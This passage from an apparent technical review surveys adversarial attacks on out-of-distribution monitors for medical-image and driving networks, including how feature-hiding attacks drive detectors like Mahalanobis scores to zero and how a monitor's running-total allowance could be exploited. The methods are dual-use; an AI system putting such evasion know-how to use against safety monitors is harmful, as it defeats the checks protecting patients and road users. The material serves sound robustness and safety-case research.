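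Finlayson and colleagues showed that such attacks are technically feasible. They built networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. The networks were 88% to 95% accurate before the attacks. With full knowledge of each network, the researchers used PGD to reduce its accuracy to zero. When they made the attack images using a separately trained network of the same design, accuracy was almost zero for retinal photographs, 15% for X-rays and 38% for skin images. Visible patches reduced accuracy to below 10% for all three image types, even without direct access to the target network.

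The researchers also propose a defence that does not depend on a monitor recognizing the attack. The imaging device could calculate a hash, a short code derived from the image, as soon as it takes the picture. Anyone could later recalculate the hash to check whether the file had changed. This would expose the dermatologist who edits a stored photograph, but not the ophthalmologist with a patch on the lens, because the patch would already be in the image when the camera hashed it.

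### Ordinary attacks leave unusual features

Early results on detection were encouraging. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked networks for the same three diagnoses. Their three strongest attacks reduced accuracy to below 0.5% while changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. Attacks on everyday photographs often need a change of more than eight levels.

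The researchers then trained four detectors to distinguish the attacked images from unaltered ones. A kernel density detector, which measures how closely the training images of the same class surround a new image in feature space, achieved an AUROC above 99% against every attack on all three types of image. A detector trained directly on the network's features scored above 98% in every case. The other two were less reliable, and one fell to 65% on skin images against FGSM, an attack that changes the image in a single step.

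Ma and colleagues attribute the good results to how networks represent medical images. A network for everyday photographs typically responds to large parts of the image, so a small disturbance blends in. A network for medical images often responds in a simpler way and only to a small region. The attacks changed areas far from the diseased tissue, and the resulting activity stood out.

The premise seems to hold here, since the dangerous inputs did look unfamiliar to the network. Two features of the experiment limit how much it can support a safety case. The detectors were trained on attacked images, unlike an OOD monitor trained only on normal data. The attacks were also designed to fool only the diagnostic network, not to evade the detectors.

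The size of the alteration also matters. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They trained the detectors on images from one attack, then tested them on three attacks of different sizes. The test sets contained equal numbers of normal and attacked images, so random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet detector, one of the two best, and of the random forest, the weakest overall, against PGD:

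| Images | Detector | Maximum change 0.004 | Maximum change 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | ResNet | 100% | 100% |
| Lung CT | Random forest | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Mammogram | ResNet | 100% | 100% |
| Mammogram | Random forest | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Brain MRI | ResNet | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Brain MRI | Random forest | 86.9% | 97.9% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one brightness level. Detection generally improved as the changes grew, because larger changes disturb the features more. Joel and colleagues find this reassuring, since the hardest changes to detect also do the least harm to the diagnosis.

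That reassurance depends on the detector. With a maximum change of 0.004, PGD reduced the diagnostic networks' accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. The accuracies before and after each attack add up to about 100%, so the attack probably reversed almost every diagnosis, including the wrong ones. An attacker would have little to gain from a larger change, and at this size the random forest detector classified only two in three mammograms correctly. As in the earlier study, the attacker had full access to the diagnostic network but did not design the attack to evade a detector.

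### An attack that hides in normal features

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether an attacker could reverse a diagnosis without leaving these traces. They began by working out why ordinary attacks leave them. Suppose an attacker wants a network to change its answer from class 0 to class 1. Let z_i be one of the features just before the output, w_i0 and w_i1 the weights that connect it to the two classes, and p_1 the probability that the network currently gives to class 1. The gradient that guides the attack is

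∂J/∂z_i = (1 − p_1)(w_i0 − w_i1)

where J is the loss that the attacker wants to reduce. The weights are fixed and 1 − p_1 is always positive, so the gradient never changes sign. Each step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction, and the feature ends up far outside its normal range.

A network's features are particularly sensitive to small changes in medical images. The researchers altered images by at most one brightness level to maximize the average activity in a late layer. This average rose more than fivefold for retinal photographs and by about 40% for the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10. This sensitivity makes careless attacks easier to detect, but it also gives careful attackers more control over the features.

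Their attack uses that control in four steps:

1. The attacker runs training images of the desired class through the diagnostic network and records the features at every layer.
2. At each layer, the attacker fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal features as a set of clusters, each with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ.
3. For the image under attack, the attacker finds the most likely cluster at each layer.
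4. The attacker changes the pixels to produce the wrong diagnosis while also pulling the features towards those clusters.

The attacker does this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

J_total = J_diagnosis + Σ_l (λ_l / 2)(f_l(x) − μ_l)ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (f_l(x) − μ_l)

The large Σ_l at the start of the penalty sums over the layers l. The features at layer l are f_l(x), and λ_l is that layer's weight. The expression after λ_l / 2 is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the attack minimizes almost the same quantity that some monitors use as their novelty score.

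In an extended version of the study, Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, tested the method on 3,663 retinal photographs, 5,863 chest X-rays and 1,486 brain CT scans. They trained or calibrated six detectors on images from ordinary attacks, then measured how many attacked images each one caught when it was allowed to reject 10% of normal images. The table shows the detection rates for ordinary PGD and for PGD with the added penalty, both limited to one brightness level in 256:

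| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.6% → 13.2% | 100% → 50.5% | 100% → 23.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 98.6% → 35.5% | 100% → 1.5% | 100% → 23.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 51.5% |
| Neural network | 100% → 8.2% | 100% → 0% | not reported |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 9.1% → 0% | 22.7% → 0% | 100% → 1.5% |

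The attack still produced the wrong diagnosis for 99.5% of the retinal photographs, 90.9% of the chest X-rays and all the brain scans. On the retinal photographs, the kernel density detector's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 86.8%. This miss rate is P(monitor silent | error) for attacked images in the safety calculation.

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of zero on the chest X-rays, which means that it consistently scored attacked images as more normal than genuine ones. The attack had pulled their features closer to the average than those of genuine images. A defender could flag images that are unusually close to the average, but an attacker who expected this could stop at a typical distance.

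Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every parameter of the diagnostic network but not which detector the hospital used, so their attack is not fully adaptive. They guessed that the detector looks for unusual features, as many detectors do. Attacks aimed at one detector were less effective against others. On retinal photographs, an attack that targeted the kernel density score reduced that detector's AUROC to 52%, close to chance, but the neural-network detector still achieved 95%. Yao and colleagues' attack reduced the two detectors' AUROCs to 74% and 60%, respectively.

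The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker had less information. In the original study, Yao and colleagues repeated it on retinal photographs with an attacker who knew only the diagnostic network's design, and they raised the limit to four brightness levels. Against one common design, the ordinary attack produced the wrong diagnosis 83% of the time and the hidden version 68%. The hidden version succeeded less often, but it reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 100% to 9%.

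An attacker who knows the detector can optimize against it directly. Outside medicine, *TriScore* (2026) found that such an attacker could get 86–99% of images misclassified without detection, depending on the network, when the detector's false-alarm rate was set to 5%.

These are all joint attacks, which start from an image that the network would normally read correctly. *RODEO* (2025) tests attacks on the novelty score itself, including on medical images. One detector, trained with random noise as its examples of unfamiliar images, had an AUROC of 59% on head CT scans and 45% on brain MRI scans before any attack. PGD reduced both to below 1%. Little can be inferred from these figures about stronger monitors, because the detector was already close to chance, but they show that an attacker can almost completely reverse a detector's ranking.

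Newer attacks also avoid making changes far from the diseased tissue, another of the traces that Ma and colleagues identified. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to locate the lesion in a skin or retinal image and a second to alter only that area, with a penalty for disturbing its texture. On retinal images with five grades of disease, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average across different pairings of the network used to craft it and the network under attack. The researchers measured concealment by how similar the altered image was to the original. They did not test the attack against a detector, so it is unclear whether keeping the changes inside the lesion also keeps the novelty score low.

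### Whether radiologists notice altered images

Doctors can catch some of the errors these attacks cause. If an attacker changes each pixel by one brightness level, a tumour remains as visible as before, so a radiologist who examines the image will see it and can question a negative result from the network. This safeguard works only if someone reads the image independently. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image-analysis system that can make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

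An attacker can also change what the image shows. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained generative networks to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from those of cancer patients. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women. A diagnostic network correctly classified 363 of the original test images but reversed its answer on the altered versions of 251 of them (69%). Removing cancer succeeded more often than adding it, in 42 of 44 cases.

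If the cancer no longer appears in such an image, an output of "no cancer" from the diagnostic network is a reasonable description of the image but the wrong diagnosis for the patient. A monitor that compares the image with normal mammograms may have little to detect.

The researchers asked five breast-imaging specialists to judge whether images were real. Half of the 436 images were altered. The specialists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed beside them, and judged a new set of 440. In the table, "real images doubted" includes the few that a specialist marked as uncertain:

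| Reader's experience | Altered images caught, before → after training | Real images doubted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 6% → 15% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 35% → 51% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 0% → 3% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 6% → 5% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% → 27% | 39% → 35% |

Before training, the specialists missed 29% to 71% of the altered images. Experience did not predict who would do best. Training clearly helped the reader with 12 years of experience, who caught many more altered images and doubted few real ones. The reader with 13 years also caught more, but doubted half of the real images. The least experienced reader became worse at spotting alterations.

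Detecting altered images would be harder in a clinic in some ways. The specialists in the study were looking for fakes and had no diagnosis to make, while a radiologist normally looks for disease and has little reason to suspect the file. Altered images would also be much rarer. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, a reader as good as the best in the study would wrongly doubt 500 to 600 real images for each altered one, and would still miss the altered one about three times in ten. However, radiologists have earlier scans and clinical notes, which the specialists in the study did not. Zhou and colleagues note that these can reveal when someone has replaced an entire image, because the new one will not match the patient's history.

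## Average detection rates and worst-case detection rates

In Yao and colleagues' tests, one detector caught almost every ordinary attack on retinal photographs but missed most attacks designed to make the images' features resemble those of normal images. Both results are correct because a miss rate depends on both the detector and how the inputs are chosen. The second premise, that tested miss rates hold in operation, therefore depends on who or what chooses the inputs after deployment.

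### Two definitions of the miss rate

Let D be the distribution from which testers draw inputs that should raise an alarm. The average miss rate is the probability that such an input scores at or below the threshold:

average miss rate = P(s(x) ≤ τ), with x drawn from D

The worst-case miss rate gives an attacker a perturbation budget ε and counts an input as missed if any permitted change silences the monitor:

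worst-case miss rate = P(min s(x + δ) ≤ τ, over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε), with x drawn from D

In a joint attack, the change that evades the detector must also make the network err. An evasion attacker is free to change nothing, so the worst-case miss rate can never be lower than the average miss rate, but it can be far higher. Suppose a detector flags images that score above τ = 0.50 and gives every unfamiliar test image a score of 0.51. Its average miss rate is zero, but an attacker who can lower each score by 0.01 raises the miss rate to 100%. A detector that gives the same images a score of 0.99 would still detect them all under this attack, although both detectors have the same average miss rate.

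Adding random noise to the test images does not reveal the difference either. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. A simple score might add them up, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.0001. Noise that randomly moves every number up or down by 8/255 typically changes this score by about 0.001, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the score, reducing it by 0.47. Real scores are more complex, but gradient attacks exploit the same effect.

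### What 3,000 tests without a miss can show

Suppose a monitor catches all 3,000 unfamiliar inputs in a test. If its true miss rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. When a monitor misses nothing, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs tested, so a limit of 0.01% takes 30,000 inputs without a miss.

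The tests must be independent. At ten images a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover five minutes of driving and might show a single unfamiliar object, in which case they are closer to one test than to 3,000.

The inputs in operation must also come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Guerin and colleagues state this condition for their own measures and acknowledge that assuming it in a real application would need strong justification.

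An attacker who chooses the inputs violates this condition, even without altering any pixels. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.05% has about a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. An attacker with a copy of that monitor would need to try 2,000 unfamiliar images, on average, to find one it misses. If the attacker then presents that image every time, the monitor misses every attack, although its average miss rate has not changed.

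A lower average miss rate only lengthens an attacker's search for an input that the monitor misses. Stoica and colleagues measured about 11 milliseconds per image for their detector on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a million tries take just over three hours, and an attacker who can follow the gradient needs far fewer tries.

Testers can estimate the worst-case miss rate by attacking each test image. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed one may mean only that the search was too weak. Attack tests therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, and an upper bound requires a mathematical proof.

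### Sixteen detectors under attacks on the classifier

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite for OOD detectors, covers natural distribution shift but not adversarial inputs. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) extended it with attacks and tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which engineers can add to a trained network without retraining it. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the much larger 1,000-class ImageNet, and a 200-class version of ImageNet.

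The researchers used FGSM, PGD and two other attacks:

- **DeepFool** looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.
- **Masked PGD** changes only a small square, but without limiting how far its pixels may move. The square measured 8 by 8 pixels on the CIFAR images and 60 by 60 on ImageNet.

FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels out of 255 on the CIFAR images and four on ImageNet. PGD and DeepFool changed the classifier's answer for more than 99.8% of images on every network.

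All four attacks targeted only the classifier, so the experiment measured how well detectors notice an attacker who isn't trying to evade them. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors at distinguishing attacked images from unaltered ones. The ImageNet figures are for the 1,000-class version and a ResNet-50 network.

| Score | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: DeepFool | ImageNet: masked PGD |
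|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 43.6% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2% | 85.8% | 55.7% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5% | 79.6% | 99.95% | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 65.1% | 51.0% |

On ImageNet, PGD reduced 12 of the 16 detectors to an AUROC below 6%, and nine to below 1%. These detectors almost always ranked the attacked images as more familiar than the genuine ones. Many of them rely on the classifier's output. PGD keeps changing the image after the classifier gets it wrong, which probably makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer than it normally is in the right one.

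The Mahalanobis detector caught nearly every PGD image on ImageNet but did no better than chance against DeepFool. A developer who tested it only with PGD would have reported an almost perfect result. No detector exceeded 66% against DeepFool on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the highest softmax value detected DeepFool images better than the other 15 scores did. This is probably because DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the classifier with low confidence.

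A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many inputs it should flag. With the threshold set to accept 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis detector missed 48% of the PGD images, and no other detector missed fewer.

Lorenz and colleagues propose a four-level roadmap for testing detectors:

1. Use strong attacks at full strength, and avoid FGSM because its single step is too weak.
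2. Test on realistic images and several networks, not only on a small network trained on CIFAR-10.
3. Plan for countermeasures. For example, if part of the detector has no usable gradient, an attacker can substitute a smooth approximation.
4. Use adaptive attacks, including changes that make unfamiliar inputs pass as familiar.

They would like every new detector to complete at least level 1, and they do not consider level 4 the ultimate goal of OOD detection. Level 1 is a reasonable minimum for research papers, but a safety case that must address deliberate attack needs level 4, because the lower levels do not fully test a detector against an attacker who designs inputs to evade it. Their own experiments correspond to levels 1 and 2.

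### Attacks on the detector itself

Researchers had already attacked novelty scores directly. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reported that leading detectors "can fail catastrophically" when an attacker alters familiar or unfamiliar images. It proposed ALOE, a defence that trains the network on attacked images of both kinds.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that the tests of such defences had been too easy. The test of ALOE on CIFAR-10 had allowed changes of only one brightness level, and other researchers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD on the detection score itself and allowed eight levels. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

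| Detector | No attack | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both kinds attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis score | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN (feature version) | 97.1% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ALOE with softmax score | 84.3% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The vision transformer scored highest of all the detectors before the attack and among the lowest after it. ATD, the researchers' own defence, trains a discriminator, a network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, on attacked images of both kinds and on artificial unfamiliar examples from a second network. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATD's score fell from 87.7% to 55.3% when both kinds of image were attacked, only slightly better than chance.

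The study also found that OSAD, an earlier defence, had an AUROC of 81.3% when PGD altered familiar images to fool the classifier, but only 54.4% when PGD targeted the detector instead. Tests that attack only the classifier can therefore make a detector look much more robust than it is.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the best recent figures come from tests that do not attack the detector. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on attacked images and measured its robustness with standard classifier attacks. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, PGD reduced the network's AUROC from 95.8% to 94.7%, while ATD scored 79.6% in the same test. With CIFAR-100, the network's AUROC rose under PGD, from 87.3% to 88.1%. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the worst-case AUROC cannot be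 higher than the AUROC without an attack, and these figures therefore do not measure the worst case.

The defence is also meant to accept a familiar image even after an attacker has altered it, whereas Lorenz and colleagues count it as a miss when a detector accepts an attacked image. Accepting the image avoids a needless alarm if the network's output is still correct, but misses an error if the output is wrong. A robustness figure therefore supports a safety case only if it is reported with the network's accuracy on the same attacked images.

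*TriScore* confirms on ImageNet that good results on ordinary unfamiliar images do not predict good results under attack. The study compared its detector with 15 others on four networks, using ten classifier attacks. Averaged over the networks, CADRef was the best detector on ordinary unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 87.1%, but its AUROC for distinguishing attacked images from genuine ones was only about 59%. TriScore had a lower AUROC on ordinary images (82.7%) but the highest on attacked ones (about 66%). It combines the energy score, how close the classifier is to changing its answer, and how much the answer changes when the image is flipped or cropped. An attack that leaves one of these signals looking normal may disturb another, but an attacker who designs the image around all three can still usually evade detection.

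Training on attacked images gives partial protection against attacks on the detector. *RODEO* trains its detector this way and includes generated examples of unfamiliar images. A PGD attack reduced its AUROC from 87.4% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.3% to 68.6% on head CT scans. On photographs of industrial products, AUROC fell from 61.5% to 14.9%. In another test, a version trained without attacked images dropped from 84.3% to zero.

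*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, to test existing detectors that learn from a single class of normal images. On CIFAR-10, seven standard detectors had AUROCs between 0.7% and 16.6%, and the best of three detectors designed to resist attacks reached only 29.6%.

Stoica and colleagues' detector, ROSS, needs no retraining. It makes 25 noisy copies of the image, computes an existing novelty score for each and takes the median. If the median already indicates a familiar image, ROSS makes the score more familiar still, and it does so more strongly the more closely the copies agree. The amount of noise controls a trade-off, shown here as the AUROC on CIFAR-10 under evasion attacks of increasing size:

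| Noise level | No attack | 2 brightness levels | 4 brightness levels | 8 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

Without ROSS, the underlying score fell to 3.5% at eight levels, so ROSS is a large improvement. But the middle setting was only slightly better than chance at eight levels, and the noisiest setting was robust mainly because its accuracy was already low. On the harder CIFAR-100, no version of ROSS exceeded 45% under the same attack.

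The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the underlying score, not that of ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself by averaging gradients over the noise, but that attack was slightly weaker. This is some evidence that the table does not overstate ROSS's robustness, although a better adaptive attack may exist.

Detectors without a usable gradient can also be attacked. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacked detectors that compare a new image with its nearest neighbours among a few normal examples. This comparison is hard to differentiate, so the attack used a small network trained to predict the detector's score and followed that network's gradient. The AUROC fell from above 75% to about 21–34%. With four normal examples, a defence raised it to 76.2%, 61.8% and 59.4% on three industrial image datasets.

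The most complete evasion came from heavily altered images. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, distorted CIFAR-10 photographs so much that volunteers could correctly identify fewer than one in ten, while the network kept giving the original label with nearly full confidence. There were only five volunteers, but the detector results do not depend on the human test. At thresholds that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, detectors based on the softmax value or the energy score flagged none of the distorted images, while a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them.

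Borji then modified the attack to include a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance. The detection rate fell from 100% to zero, while the network still gave the original label every time. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different data, also caught none of the images, so the attacker needed to know the type of detector but not its exact parameters. One variant of the detector seemed to resist the attack, but its false-alarm rate on new images was 77% instead of the intended 5%.

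### How much of the worst case an attacker can reach

A worst case defined by a mathematical budget may overstate what a real attacker can do, because the budget in most of these experiments allows the attacker to set every pixel separately. That is realistic for someone who edits a stored medical scan, but not for someone who can only place an object in front of a car's camera. None of these benchmarks included attacks through a real camera.

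Attacks can also be weaker when the attacker knows less about the system. In a related field, *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) tested a system that determines which source produced an AI-generated image. An attack made without the system's parameters, and limited to changes of eight brightness levels, reduced its AUROC from 100% to only 95.2%. An attack that used the parameters reduced AUROC to 14.7% under the same limit, and to 31.1% when limited to one level.

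OOD detectors show similar gaps. ATD's AUROC was 86.5% to 92.8% on images that Azizmalayeri and colleagues crafted against other detectors, compared with 69.3% under direct attack. Stoica and colleagues found that black-box attacks could not reliably weaken ROSS within eight levels. In Borji's ImageNet tests, a second network kept the original label for only about 10% of the distorted images, and for almost none at the largest distortions. An attacker would therefore need access to the target network or a close copy.

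Some benchmark figures also exaggerate the danger because they come from tests that attack the familiar and unfamiliar images at once. ATD's 69.3% and the vision transformer's zero are two examples. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively doubles the attacker's budget. An attacker who wants to get one unfamiliar object past a monitor can alter that object, but usually not the ordinary scenes with which the benchmark compares it. When only the unfamiliar images were attacked, which is closer to this situation, the vision transformer scored 49.5%.

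Despite these objections, the average miss rate is still not a safe estimate, and keeping the monitor secret offers little protection. Borji's second detector failed even though the attack never used its parameters, and images crafted to evade TriScore also evaded several other detectors. A fixed limit of eight brightness levels can also understate the danger, because it is a research convention that doesn't constrain an attacker with a printed patch. In Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet tests, 15 of the 16 detectors did no better than about chance against a square patch, and most did far worse.

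For a given system, the question can be tested experimentally. Engineers would first have to establish whether an attacker could alter the stored file, the lens or only objects in the scene. They would also need to know whether the attacker could buy a copy of the product, how many attempts the product would allow and whether the attacker could see its alarms.

A team that knows how the monitor works would then craft inputs within those limits and present them to the complete system. For a camera, the team would use printed or built objects under realistic viewing conditions. It would record the miss rate at the threshold used in operation, because an AUROC does not give that rate. It would also measure the false-alarm rate on new data to rule out an error like the one Borji found.

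Running the same attacks digitally, with full control of the pixels, would show how much the physical limits protect the monitor. The attacks should also pass some basic checks. More search steps or a larger budget should not make an attack less successful, and a very large budget should defeat almost any detector. If it does not, the attack is probably faulty.

If the team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, its true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the methods the team used, so a new method of attack would require a new test.

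## Attacks on the monitors of driving systems

An attacker who can reach a car only through its camera has less control over the image than in most of the benchmark attacks. The monitor receives ten or twenty images a second, so it can combine weak signs from several of them. The car also reacts to the network's output, which changes the next image.

Some of these constraints favour the attacker. An attack on a moving car only has to last long enough to cause one wrong manoeuvre, and small perception errors can build up from frame to frame.

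### A monitor that accumulates evidence

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an early monitor of this kind, built for an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A network estimates the distance from the camera image, and a learned controller uses that distance and the car's speed to choose the braking force. The car should stop 1 to 3 metres short of the stopped car.

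The network was trained on 8,160 images with at most light rain, and its estimates on similar test images were off by 0.56 metres on average. Heavier rain affected only the images, not tyre grip, but in one run it increased the error to almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

The monitor handles each image in four steps:

1. **It computes novelty scores.** A variational autoencoder, which produces a slightly different reconstruction each time, rebuilds the image several times. The squared difference between the image and each reconstruction is a nonconformity score, another name for a novelty score.
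2. **It converts the scores to p-values.** The researchers set aside 2,040 familiar images for calibration and scored them in advance. The p-value of a new score is the share of calibration images that scored at least as high. If 102 of them did, the p-value is 0.05. This use of calibration data comes from a method called conformal prediction.
3. **It combines the p-values.** Familiar images should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while unfamiliar ones should give many small values. A quantity called a martingale, M, grows when small values pile up.
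4. **It keeps a running total.** The total S rises when M stays high, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold τ.

The last two steps use these formulas, where p_i is the i-th p-value and t is the frame number:

M = ∫₀¹ Π_i b · p_i^(b−1) db

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log M_(t−1) − δ)

If b is 0.5 in the first formula, for example, each p-value multiplies the product by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 therefore multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Ten p-values of 0.01 give a product of nearly ten million. The integral averages over all values of b between 0 and 1, so the engineer does not have to choose one.

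In the second formula, the monitor subtracts δ at every frame so that brief disturbances fade. In one run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and M rose until the car had passed the sign.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a faster version that uses a network to map familiar images close to a fixed point. The score is the squared distance between the network's output and that point. This version computes one p-value per image and combines the values from the last 5, 10 or 20 frames.

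### Delay and errors in the rain tests

The researchers ran 200 simulated approaches. In 108 of them the rain stayed within the range of the training data, and in the other 92 it grew heavy enough to exceed that range. Depending on the settings, the monitors raised zero to two false alarms and missed none of the 92 cases. They detected the heavier rain an average of 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.04 seconds) after it left the range. A car at 97 km/h travels 16 to 28 metres in that time.

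These counts are encouraging but small. Zero misses in 92 runs is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. If each run lasted seven seconds, like the example in the paper, the 108 familiar runs total about 13 minutes of driving. A monitor with no false alarms in that time could still raise one about every four minutes. The researchers searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames and don't mention using separate runs for that search, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

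The simulation stopped as soon as the monitor raised an alarm. The delay therefore shows how much time a fallback would have had, but not whether it would have prevented a crash. The setting with 20 reconstructions was too slow, because it took about 75 milliseconds and a new image arrived every 50. Ten reconstructions took 37 milliseconds, and the faster version took about 2.

Reconstruction error may not be the best basis for such a monitor. A 2026 study compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images under three weather effects and four adversarial attacks. Distance-based detectors gave better and steadier results, while reconstruction-based detectors were less reliable under attack. The study ranked the detectors on images and did not test them during driving.

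### Painted lines and altered images

Cai and Koutsoukos then tested their monitor on a physically plausible attack against a network that converts camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. In the simulator, two black lines painted on the road at a right-hand corner misled the network. In 105 runs with different line positions and angles, the car crashed 69 times, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 105.

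The researchers designed the lines to mislead the steering network and did not try to keep the novelty score low. They left open how to design an attack on both the network and the monitor. They also give no false-alarm rate for this system, whose monitor was trained on only 506 images in two kinds of weather. A perfect detection rate is hard to interpret without runs on unpainted roads.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, again studies the emergency brake. Its monitor merges the distance network with the autoencoder, so that the code for each image depends on the estimated distance. If an attack makes a nearby car appear to be 100 metres away, the autoencoder rebuilds a picture of a distant car. That picture matches the camera image poorly,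 so the novelty score rises.

The attack used FGSM to change each pixel by about five brightness levels out of 255, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1. It pushed the distance estimate towards 100 metres. In one run, the error reached almost 20 metres and the car crashed. The monitor made no errors across 100 normal and 100 attacked runs at any of six settings. Its average delay was 1 to 9 frames, or at most 0.45 seconds.

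The attacker in this experiment knew the distance network but did not take the monitor into account, since the attack's objective included only the error in the estimated distance and not the reconstruction error. FGSM is also a weak test, as Lorenz and colleagues warned. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such pixel changes may be impossible to produce physically, and leave attacks that evade the monitor to future work.

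An adaptive attacker would have to make the network report a distant car while the autoencoder still reproduces the nearby one. These goals conflict, which may make the attack difficult, but the experiment did not measure how difficult.

### What an attacker could do with the running total

Conformal prediction limits how often familiar images produce small p-values, but it does not limit how often the monitor misses novel images. An attacker who lowers an image's novelty score also raises its p-value, so the statistical steps cannot make the monitor more robust than the score they use.

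Because the monitor accumulates evidence, an attacker must keep the score low over time, but the allowance δ permits some increase. One setting in the rain tests used ten reconstructions and δ = 6. If all ten p-values are 0.07, log M is about 5.6, which is below δ, so the running total stays at zero. An attacker could therefore keep every reconstruction worse than those of 93% of the calibration images for the whole drive without triggering an alarm. It is unknown whether changes that small can cause a dangerous error in the distance estimate.

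The other option is to attack only occasionally. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, measured how much harm this can do in CARLA. They attacked the cameras of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, while the other sensors worked normally. The attacks simulated three kinds of interference:

- Sound waves disturb the camera's image stabilizer and blur the picture.
- Electromagnetic signals add coloured strips to the picture.
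- Small digital changes make object detectors report "ghost" objects that do not exist.

The attacker could not query the driving systems or see their parameters. The researchers scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The table shows the scores under the blur attack:

| Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
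|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

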